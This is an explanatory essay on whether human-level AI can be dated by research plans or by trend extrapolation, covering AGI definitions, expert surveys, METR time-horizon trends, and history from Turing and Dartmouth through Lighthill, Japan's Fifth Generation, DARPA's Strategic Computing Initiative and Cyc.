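# Can human-level AI be reached by a deliberate research program, or only forecast from trends?

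## Two ways to date human-level AI: a plan and a trend

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a typical adult can do. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will come, partly because they have been answering different questions. In a 2010 essay, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long tried to build such a machine, contrasted his own estimate with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both estimates were for the Singularity, the point at which machines far outstrip human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil's date of 2045 was a guess at when the Singularity would most likely happen, while Goertzel's "ten years" was a guess at how soon it could happen if someone funded a concerted effort to bring it about.

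### What counts as human-level

Since about 2005, most researchers have used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for human-level AI that is meant to be general rather than skilled in one specialty. According to TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss came up with the phrase while looking for a title for a book Goertzel was editing. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997. In TechRadar's account, the group wanted a name for superintelligence, which is beyond human level. People who use the term have never agreed on what level of ability it refers to.

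*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult, which is a stricter standard than matching a typical adult. It proposes checking this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's definition, quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter in one respect, since the system must outperform people and not just match them, and looser in another, since it excludes unpaid work.

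Some critics doubt that any such bar makes sense. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ by culture, schooling and the tools available to them, and that nobody has settled which tasks should count or how to combine the scores. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults this description for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. These objections are serious for a forecast that names no test, but much less so for one that fixes the tasks and the comparison group in advance, because two people who accept the same test can compare their dates even if the test is somewhat arbitrary.

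Two technology executives skipped that step in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google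 told Musser that AGI came with language models, while Goertzel, who uses Astra in his own work, finds that the model lacks a creative spark. People who accept the same measurements can therefore date AGI's arrival years apart.

Baby-level AI is a machine with the perception, physical understanding and learning ability of an infant or toddler. Adult-level AI can do the intellectual work of an educated adult. Children reach the baby level first, but machines need not, and specialists disagree about which level AI will reach first.

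### Plans and trends

A plan-based forecast is a date derived from a list of the remaining work and the effort available to do it. The list may be a roadmap, which is an ordered set of milestones leading to the goal. The effort may be ordinary research or a crash program, which is a short, heavily funded push toward one goal, such as the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

A trend-based forecast extends a measured curve, such as computing power per dollar, until it reaches a chosen level. Kurzweil forecasts this way. According to notes on his 2006 talk by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he told AI researchers that timing is the key to success in invention and that one should study technology trends and mathematical models of them.

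Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, class a prediction as a timeline if it gives a date for a milestone, and as a plan if it claims that anyone who carries out certain steps will succeed. One of their examples of a plan is to scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer. They also separate causal models, which derive an outcome from its causes, from non-causal models, which extend a pattern without explaining it. Their example of a highly successful non-causal model is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The advantage of a causal model is that its answer changes when the facts do. A bare extrapolation cannot show what would happen if funding doubled or stopped, because it contains no term for funding.

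### Possible, achievable, likely

People arguing about dates often mix up three questions: whether human-level AI is possible, how soon people could reach it with full effort, and when it will probably arrive.

Some philosophers have denied that human-level AI is possible. In 1961, J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that no machine can match a human mind. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, and Lucas held that humans can recognise the truth of such sentences. Armstrong and Sotala say this argument tacitly assumes that a program on a real computer is more like a logically perfect reasoner than like a person, who is inconsistent and copes anyway. They also discuss Bruce Edmonds's demonstration that no intelligence can perform better than average in every circumstance. This result does not rule out a machine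 that outperforms every human in every situation a human would ever encounter. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that most experts in the relevant industries now agree that AGI is possible but disagree about when it will arrive.

Researchers can agree that human-level AI is possible and still disagree about when it will arrive, but surveys can blur the two questions. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, cite a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers in which 41% answered "never" when asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. A respondent might pick "never" because they think such a simulation is impossible, or because they expect that nobody will make the effort to finish it.

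How soon people could reach human-level AI depends on how hard they try, and that condition is easily forgotten. At a conference in 2009, Goertzel recalled his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and said, perhaps in jest, that he now had seven years left. But The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the ten-year estimate applied only if we really tried. On a strict reading, the ten years had not yet started, because that effort had not begun.

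Goertzel and colleagues asked the same people both questions. In March 2009 they surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working directly on AGI, about when AI would reach several milestones, first under ordinary funding and then with $100 billion a year going into the field. The median date at 50% confidence was 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the hypothetical funding changed predictions by only a few years. Many participants thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable researchers, and several expected massive funding to slow the work by turning scholars into administrators. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adds that participants were most sceptical of funding concentrated in a few approaches.

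So these specialists thought the achievable date for human-level AI was close to the likely one. The evidence is imperfect because a typing error changed $100 billion to $1 billion on some of the forms and, as AI Impacts points out, people who attend such a conference are probably optimists about timing. But self-interest does not explain their doubt that a funding boom would help much, since they stood to gain from one.

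### Putting the two together

A rule of elementary probability, the law of total probability, connects the conditional forecast to the unconditional one. For any year T:

P(human-level AI by T) = sum over effort levels of P(effort level) × P(human-level AI by T, given that effort level)

Suppose only two levels of effort are possible. There is a 20% chance that someone runs a full research program, which would have a 60% chance of reaching human-level AI by year T. Otherwise, research continues at its ordinary pace and has a 10% chance of reaching it by then.

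| Effort | Chance of this effort | Chance of success by T, given the effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Ordinary research | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The same person can be right to tell a funder that a program would probably work if funded and to give the public cautious odds of one in five.

The sum also helps to show where people disagree. If two people differ only over whether a program will be funded, news about budgets will settle the matter, not research results. Raising the chance of a full program from 20% to 50% raises the total from 20% to 35%. The program matters less if, in the spirit of the AGI-09 answers, it would lift the chance of success only from 10% to 15%. The total is then 11% with a 20% chance of a full program, and only 15% even if the program is guaranteed.

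Missed dates become harder to interpret. In the example, human-level AI fails to appear by year T in 80% of cases, and in nine out of ten of those cases nobody ran the program. A missed date is therefore mostly evidence about ordinary research. If nobody ran the program, the optimist's forecast isn't confirmed either, because it only covers what happens when the program is run.

The 60% in the table may overstate the chance that a program launched today would succeed, because governments and investors tend to fund projects once they look close to working. That chance is what matters to anyone deciding whether to start a program, and it could be much lower than 60%.

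What counts as "ordinary effort" also changes. The 2009 survey used $100 billion a year as its example of massive funding. By September 2026 the idea of AGI had, in Musser's words, "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Not all of that money pays for research, but a 2009 forecast that assumed business as usual was based on conditions that no longer exist.

### What a plan needs

A plan yields a sound date only if it lists every missing piece, the planner can estimate how long each will take, and the pieces work together once they exist. Small doubts about each piece add up quickly. If a design has ten pieces, each with an independent 90% chance of working on schedule, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. An omitted piece does more harm than a doubtful one, because the schedule allows no time for it.

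Outsiders find it hard to judge whether a research plan is complete. At the same 2009 conference, the engineer Itamar Arel presented a system modelled loosely on the brain's cortex and argued that AGI could come much sooner than other speakers expected. His evidence included a program that had learned to tell smiles from frowns. The correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) saw nothing in the talk to show that AGI was close. The complaint was reasonable, because a working part shows that one item on the list is feasible but not how many others are missing.

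Planners can reduce this risk by dating nearer milestones, which they can check. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News (2026). *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement came in the month Altman had named, but OpenAI judged its own work by its own definition, so this is weak evidence that the company can date a milestone eleven months ahead. The March 2028 target is a harder test because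 it was set more than twice as far ahead, but a machine could meet it without being able to do the full range of work that an adult can.

### What a trend needs

A trend forecaster doesn't need to know which pieces are missing, but must assume that the curve measures the right thing, that the threshold for human-level AI is set at the right level, and that the trend will continue.

The evaluation group METR tracks AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR found in 2025 that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that for 2024–25 alone it doubled every four months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, requires roughly seven and a half doublings, which would take more than four years at the slower pace and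 two and a half at the faster one.

The forecast depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the slope of the trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about two and a half years of progress at the seven-month pace. Both sets consist largely of software work, which is only part of what an adult can do.

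These differences affect the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the forecasting group originally used METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A researcher at METR objected that the group's model, which has 33 parameters, is "extremely sensitive" to the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight parameters. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but its curve may still be wrong.

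Whether a trend continues depends on what drives it, including deliberate effort. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon to growth in computing power. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. They checked part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They compared only existing models, so the effect of an actual slowdown remains a prediction. Computing power grows because companies pay for it, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a $1 trillion computing cluster, conceivable by about 2030, is probably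 close to the most the US economy could sustain.

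## The first estimates of the work required, 1950 to 1973

### Turing's sum

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest estimates of the labour involved. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he guessed that a machine would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage to play his imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He added that condition because he thought the brain used most of its capacity to retain visual impressions. By his figures, a program of that size would be half as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The game is now called the Turing test, and passing it is a looser standard than doing the full range of an adult's work.

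He expected hardware to be the easy part. Storage of 10^7 digits was already practicable, and the components of existing machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. What remained was mostly programming. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty workers could finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The multiplication is:

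60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000 digits

The sum is correct if the team works every day of the year. With 250 working days a year, the team would write 750 million digits in 50 years and need about 67 years to finish. The difference matters little, because the target of 10^9 digits is itself a guess. A more serious weakness is that the sum includes only the time needed to write the program, and none for working out what to write.

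### The child machine

Turing wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. Programmers could therefore write just the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. This saves labour only if the initial state is simple, which Turing hoped but had no measurements to support. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

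Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. Experimenters would build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change likely to fix it. Rewards and punishments can't give the pupil more information than the number of them applied, so the teacher would also need a language. Turing had already taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

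The child machine is harder to use as a forecast than the calculation it replaced, because Turing gave no figure for how many designs the experimenters would have to try. If infants are born with a great deal of mental structure, much of the programming he hoped to avoid would still be needed. Researchers have since built child-like machines to test his assumption that infants start with little such structure.

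*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the mathematician I. J. Good put a date and a price on a similar route in 1962. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby-level machine would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine and set it to designing better ones. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

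### A summer at Dartmouth

The first organised effort was much smaller. In August 1955 four researchers proposed a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, for the following summer. They were John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

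In their 1955 Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon listed seven problems: programming computers to use their full capacity, getting them to use language, forming concepts with networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Like Turing, they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, "not lack of machine capacity". They expected a significant advance on one or more of the problems if a carefully selected group worked on them for a summer, which was far less than a promise of human-level AI. *AI prediction case study 1* classes the proposal as a plan that relied on expert judgment.

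McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, and its officer Robert Morison described the grant to McCarthy as "a modest gamble". IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation helped their own researchers attend.

The most concrete result shown at the 1956 workshop was Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working version when they arrived partway through, and KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself* describes it as the meeting's only substantial running demonstration. The workshop's proposal gave the field its name. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy as saying, fifty years later, that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". The $7,500 grant was too small to show what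 a concentrated effort could achieve.

### The dated predictions

In a 1957 lecture written with Newell and published in *Operations Research* in 1958, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. In the passages reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he based them on existing programs and the speed of research. Logic Theorist found proofs, and another program had learned to tell two letters apart by sight. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and another, at the University of Illinois, composed music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He had no list of remaining steps and no measured trend, so the ten-year estimate came from expert judgment.

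The table sets these predictions beside later ones by Simon and Minsky.

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | AI systems had done so by 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics will accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear date, because critics share no standard |
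| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not come true |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed; in 2026 machines still could not do much manual work |
| Minsky, 1967: few areas of intellect will remain beyond machines | "Within a generation", or roughly the 1990s | Missed; people disagreed in 2026 about whether it had come true |
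| Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it): a machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |

Some contemporaries were unimpressed. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a letter published in the same journal in 1958, recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." One man who had read about the chess program behind Simon's forecast recalled laughing "because I knew too much about chess" (Chess Programming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*).

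People often date Simon's claim about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but it comes from a 1960 essay. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage lists work that people would keep, such as handling rough physical surroundings and serving customers face to face. Simon expected people to keep these jobs because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively best. That principle would apply even if machines were better at everything, so the passage is consistent with the technical claim. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions about work held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known forecasts of progress in AI.

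Minsky's 1967 prediction rested on much the same kind of evidence as Simon's: machines that played games, learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and dealt with sentences in ordinary language. The 1970 prediction is much less secure. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot in California, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Darrach reported that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years instead.

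Minsky denied the quotation in Darrach's article and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He described the robot hurrying between offices, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the team was changing computers at the time and showed Darrach nothing. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so we can't be sure what he expected in 1970. McCarthy was already writing of five to five hundred years in 1972, because he thought some fundamental discoveries were still needed.

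### Why small successes misled

The early programs searched through possible steps toward a solution. Each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play must check 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines after two moves, one by each side. The table continues the calculation for a machine that checks a million lines a second.

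| Moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | about 107,000 years |

Hardware a thousand times faster lets a machine look only about two moves further ahead in the same time.

Newell and Simon's answer was to use heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising steps. If a rule cuts 35 moves to the best five, looking twelve moves ahead takes about four minutes. But the rule must not discard the right move, and nobody knew how to write rules that good outside narrow subjects. A small demonstration hides the difficulty because a program looking two moves ahead checks 25 lines with the rule and 1,225 without it, and either search takes about a thousandth of a second or less.

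The pioneers knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and colleagues had noted in 1955 that trying every possible answer is inefficient, and Turing had written that the choice among permitted steps separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. But they underestimated how hard it would be to find good heuristics for large, untidy problems. By 1966 a US advisory committee had found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as growing very rapidly in 1974. A few years later, researchers there found that methods from simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

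Two other assumptions made the task look smaller. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, some early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would prove to underlie all intelligent behaviour, and they expected to learn within years how people think. Shannon was more careful, although he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he pointed out that a computer can imitate another machine only if someone can describe that machine exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. In the same discussion, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he would not rule it out. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked of such hopes, "how long do we have to wait?"

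### What other researchers expected

The famous predictions came from a few people who chose to speak publicly about dates. Most early publications on AI contained no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write one. A 1972 poll took a wider sample, covering 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature*, although AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

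Muehlhauser reports that 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% chose the 50-year option, and 42% expected them to take longer (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding). About three quarters therefore chose 50 years or more. However, the options were coarse, and someone who expected such machines in 35 years might have picked 50 as the nearest answer. Muehlhauser treats the 32% as expecting them in 20 to 50 years, which leaves 42% who certainly expected them to take more than 50.

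Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, calculates that the median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years, or 2022. Almost all the later surveys she knew of had shorter medians, of thirty to forty years. She also points out that 63 people answered the question, while the main collection of old forecasts held only eleven others from before 1980. So by 1972, Simon's and Minsky's dates were much earlier than most of their colleagues expected. The poll is weaker evidence of what colleagues expected in 1957, because its respondents had seen fifteen years of slow progress since then.

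*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. Ten researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) finds that they predicted risks but put off acting on them until an uncertain time when machines would be more capable.

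### The Lighthill report

In February 1973, Michie wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that after 25 years of "fitful growth" it was becoming evident that AI was here to stay. But the British government was about to withdraw much of its support for the field. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI.

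In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and work meant to bridge the two, which was mostly building robots. The first two had purposes of their own, but he thought the bridging work was worth funding only if it connected them, and he judged that it had failed to. General-purpose programs had run into the combinatorial explosion, and the programs that did well relied heavily on what their programmers already knew about a narrow subject.

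McCarthy replied that this division left out AI's own subject. He said most people in the field aimed to study how problems relate to methods of solving them, by theory and by experiment on computers, whether or not the results had an application or resembled a brain. He added that Lighthill had given no argument for his categories, even though British researchers had explained their aims to him in writing. The two men debated the issue on BBC television at the Royal Institution in June 1973, along with Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy's objection to the classification was good, since a science can have aims of its own, but his answer to the disappointing results was weaker. His own estimate of five to five hundred years also gave a funder little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

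The British government based its decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities on the report, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. US military funding for AI also fell at about this time, but Congress had separately required the Defense Department's research agency to favour work with a military purpose. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson nevertheless remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. He also recalled that during the 1970s researchers turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs, which do a specialist's job in one narrow area, so much of the remaining money no longer paid for work on human-level AI.

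## Large programs to build intelligent machines, 1982 to 2023

In the 1980s governments and companies began to spend far more on AI than the $7,500 granted for the Dartmouth workshop. Four programs are the best-known tests of the claim that a large enough effort produces general intelligence, and the people behind each expected to need about ten years.

| Program | Years | What its leaders hoped to build | Cost |
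|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | Computers with intelligence approaching a human being's | ¥54 billion |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US | 1983–1993 | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like a human | $1 billion |
| Cyc, US | From 1984 | Enough common sense for a machine to go on learning by reading | 2,000 person-years by 2023 |
| Human Brain Project, European Union | 2013–2023 | A computer simulation of the human brain | About €600 million, of a planned €1 billion |

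### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to know what computers the country would need in the 1990s. The non-profit Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) set up a committee of professors, government scientists and managers from firms such as Hitachi and Fujitsu. According to JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981), the new machines should take in speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, and learn, associate and infer much as people do. In a summary of the study, JIPDEC (1982) expected their intelligence to be "greatly improved to approach that of a human being". The committee thought it "quite natural to hope" for such systems in about ten years, because society needed them and because chips, memories and AI research were all improving. These reasons do not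 establish how much AI research remained to be done.

In 1982 the ministry and the computer makers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a laboratory in Tokyo. Its schedule allowed three years for initial research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype. *Aim of the Project*, a statement from ICOT's 1992 demonstrations, describes inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing and logic programming as the way to implement it.

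In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine answers questions by proving things from them. Suppose Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cleo's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The machine can find Cleo's grandparent in three inferences. It matches the question to the rule, finds that Bob is Cleo's parent, and then finds that Ann is Bob's parent. ICOT wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation made about 100,000. It planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on different parts of a proof at once.

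Running programs in parallel turned out to conflict with logic programming. A program in Prolog, the main logic programming language, tries one rule, and if that leads nowhere it goes back and tries the next. Many processors doing this at once are hard to coordinate. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts how ICOT moved to languages in which the machine commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds and drops the others. This made parallel programs manageable, but a machine that has dropped a rule can miss an answer that follows from its facts. Programmers then had to write the search for alternatives themselves, which logic programming was meant to spare them.

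ICOT came close to its numerical goal. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), the Swedish computer scientist Tarnlund put the speed of its parallel machines at about 100 million inferences a second, though he allowed that his unit might not be quite the same as the original one. The institute also wrote a complete operating system and built programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving, but it had no machine that could converse, see and learn like a person.

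ICOT invited foreign researchers, most of them from its own field, to assess the project in June 1992. Shapiro (1992), whose work had prompted ICOT's change of language, compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials present. He described a "Logic Programming Mafia" whose members stood up one after another to ask for more years of funding. He agreed with them that ICOT had met its technological goals, but he thought its applications had shown only that the approach was practical, "not its conclusive superiority", partly because ICOT had built them in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project* (1992), was more critical, although he had run a similar laboratory in Europe. He thought the scientific success was beyond dispute. He had never believed in the "grand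 plan" for society, but he had expected people to be using the technology by the end of the project, and he found very few who were.

An admission like this from friendly judges is probably reliable. The causes are less settled. In *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), Carl Hewitt faults ICOT for trying to do everything with logic programs and for neglecting direct message passing between processes. Hewitt helped invent a rival system based on message passing, so he is not neutral either. Ordinary workstations also improved so quickly that they overtook ICOT's special machines, which for years were the only ones that ran ICOT's software.

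Both explanations account better for the lack of customers than for the lack of intelligence. Even if Tarnlund's figure is right and ICOT's machines were a thousand times faster than a 1982 workstation, a gain of that size does little against the combinatorial explosion, as in the chess example. ICOT had made inference much faster, but nobody had shown that slow inference was what kept computers from understanding speech or learning from experience.

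The Fifth Generation project's budget was also modest. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and the staff as around 100 young engineers. IBM spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

Defenders of the project point to those engineers, whom companies lent to ICOT and later took back. Gallaire predicted that Japanese industry would draw heavily on their skills once it wanted parallel computers. In *Evaluation Report*, Wolfgang Bibel counts hundreds of young researchers who learned the state of the art through ICOT's links with companies and universities. Tarnlund ranked the research among the best in the world, but he had decided at the outset to judge ICOT by its research plan and not by the vision that had made it famous.

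### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's announcement made the US government fear losing its lead in computing. In 1983 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began a ten-year program of its own.

DARPA's planners arranged the work in layers, starting with faster chips, then new computer architectures, then abilities such as vision, speech and expert reasoning. The top layer was three military applications: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The applications were meant to drive progress in the lower layers by setting requirements for them. For example, a vehicle that must follow a road at a given speed needs to process images at a certain rate. That rate gives the people writing vision software a target, and they can then tell the chip designers how fast the chips must be.

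Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, historians of the DARPA program, write that its imagined end product would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". They call the strategy "a master plan for an entire campaign". By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions.

A design like this is fragile because each layer depends on the one below. If the vision software is late, a faster chip will not make the vehicle work, and builders facing a fixed demonstration date will be tempted to use whatever works at the time instead of waiting for the general-purpose parts. By the late 1980s the program was clearly not going to reach the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. Insiders blamed poor integration, organisation and communication.

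Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding "deeply and brutally", in the words of the historian Pamela McCorduck. He thought the agency should "surf" instead of "dog paddle", by funding technologies that were already advancing, and that AI was not the next wave. The programs that followed in the 1990s had a different goal, and built supercomputers to simulate such things as nuclear explosions.

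DARPA stopped this crash program halfway, but the driverless vehicle, the most concrete of the three applications, suggests that the missing years would not have been enough. DARPA's researchers and their successors kept working on the problem, and in 2004 the agency offered a prize for a driverless run across the Mojave Desert. Every entrant failed. In 2005 a Stanford car completed a 212-kilometre course, though following a desert track is a small part of what an adult driver can do. This was twenty-two years after the program began, and the car used laser sensors and learning software far beyond what DARPA's contractors had in 1987.

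The DARPA program produced better by-products than Japan's. The vehicle project and a related one at Carnegie Mellon University laid the groundwork for later driverless cars. DARPA also paid for DART, a narrow logistics planning tool that the military used to move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. By a widely repeated estimate, DART had repaid the equivalent of thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI by 1995. Even if that estimate is generous, DART may have justified the program's budget, although the program missed its main goal.

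### Cyc

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, by contrast, focused on the everyday knowledge that any person has. The expert programs of the 1970s and early 1980s lacked it, so they made absurd mistakes just outside their specialties. In July 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down, at a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to Japan. He later ran the project through his own firm, Cycorp.

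A 1986 estimate attributed to Lenat was that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected that after about a decade of hand entry the system would know enough to learn mostly by reading. By 1990 he was writing of a hundred million axioms. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), the last account he published, put the effort at 2,000 person-years and the result at tens of millions of assertions.

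These figures show that Lenat's original plan greatly underestimated how many rules the project would need. The plan called for 250,000 rules in 350 person-years, or about 700 per person per year. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the actual rate was 10,000 or more. The comparison is rough because an assertion may be smaller than a rule, but Lenat's staff do not seem to have been slow.

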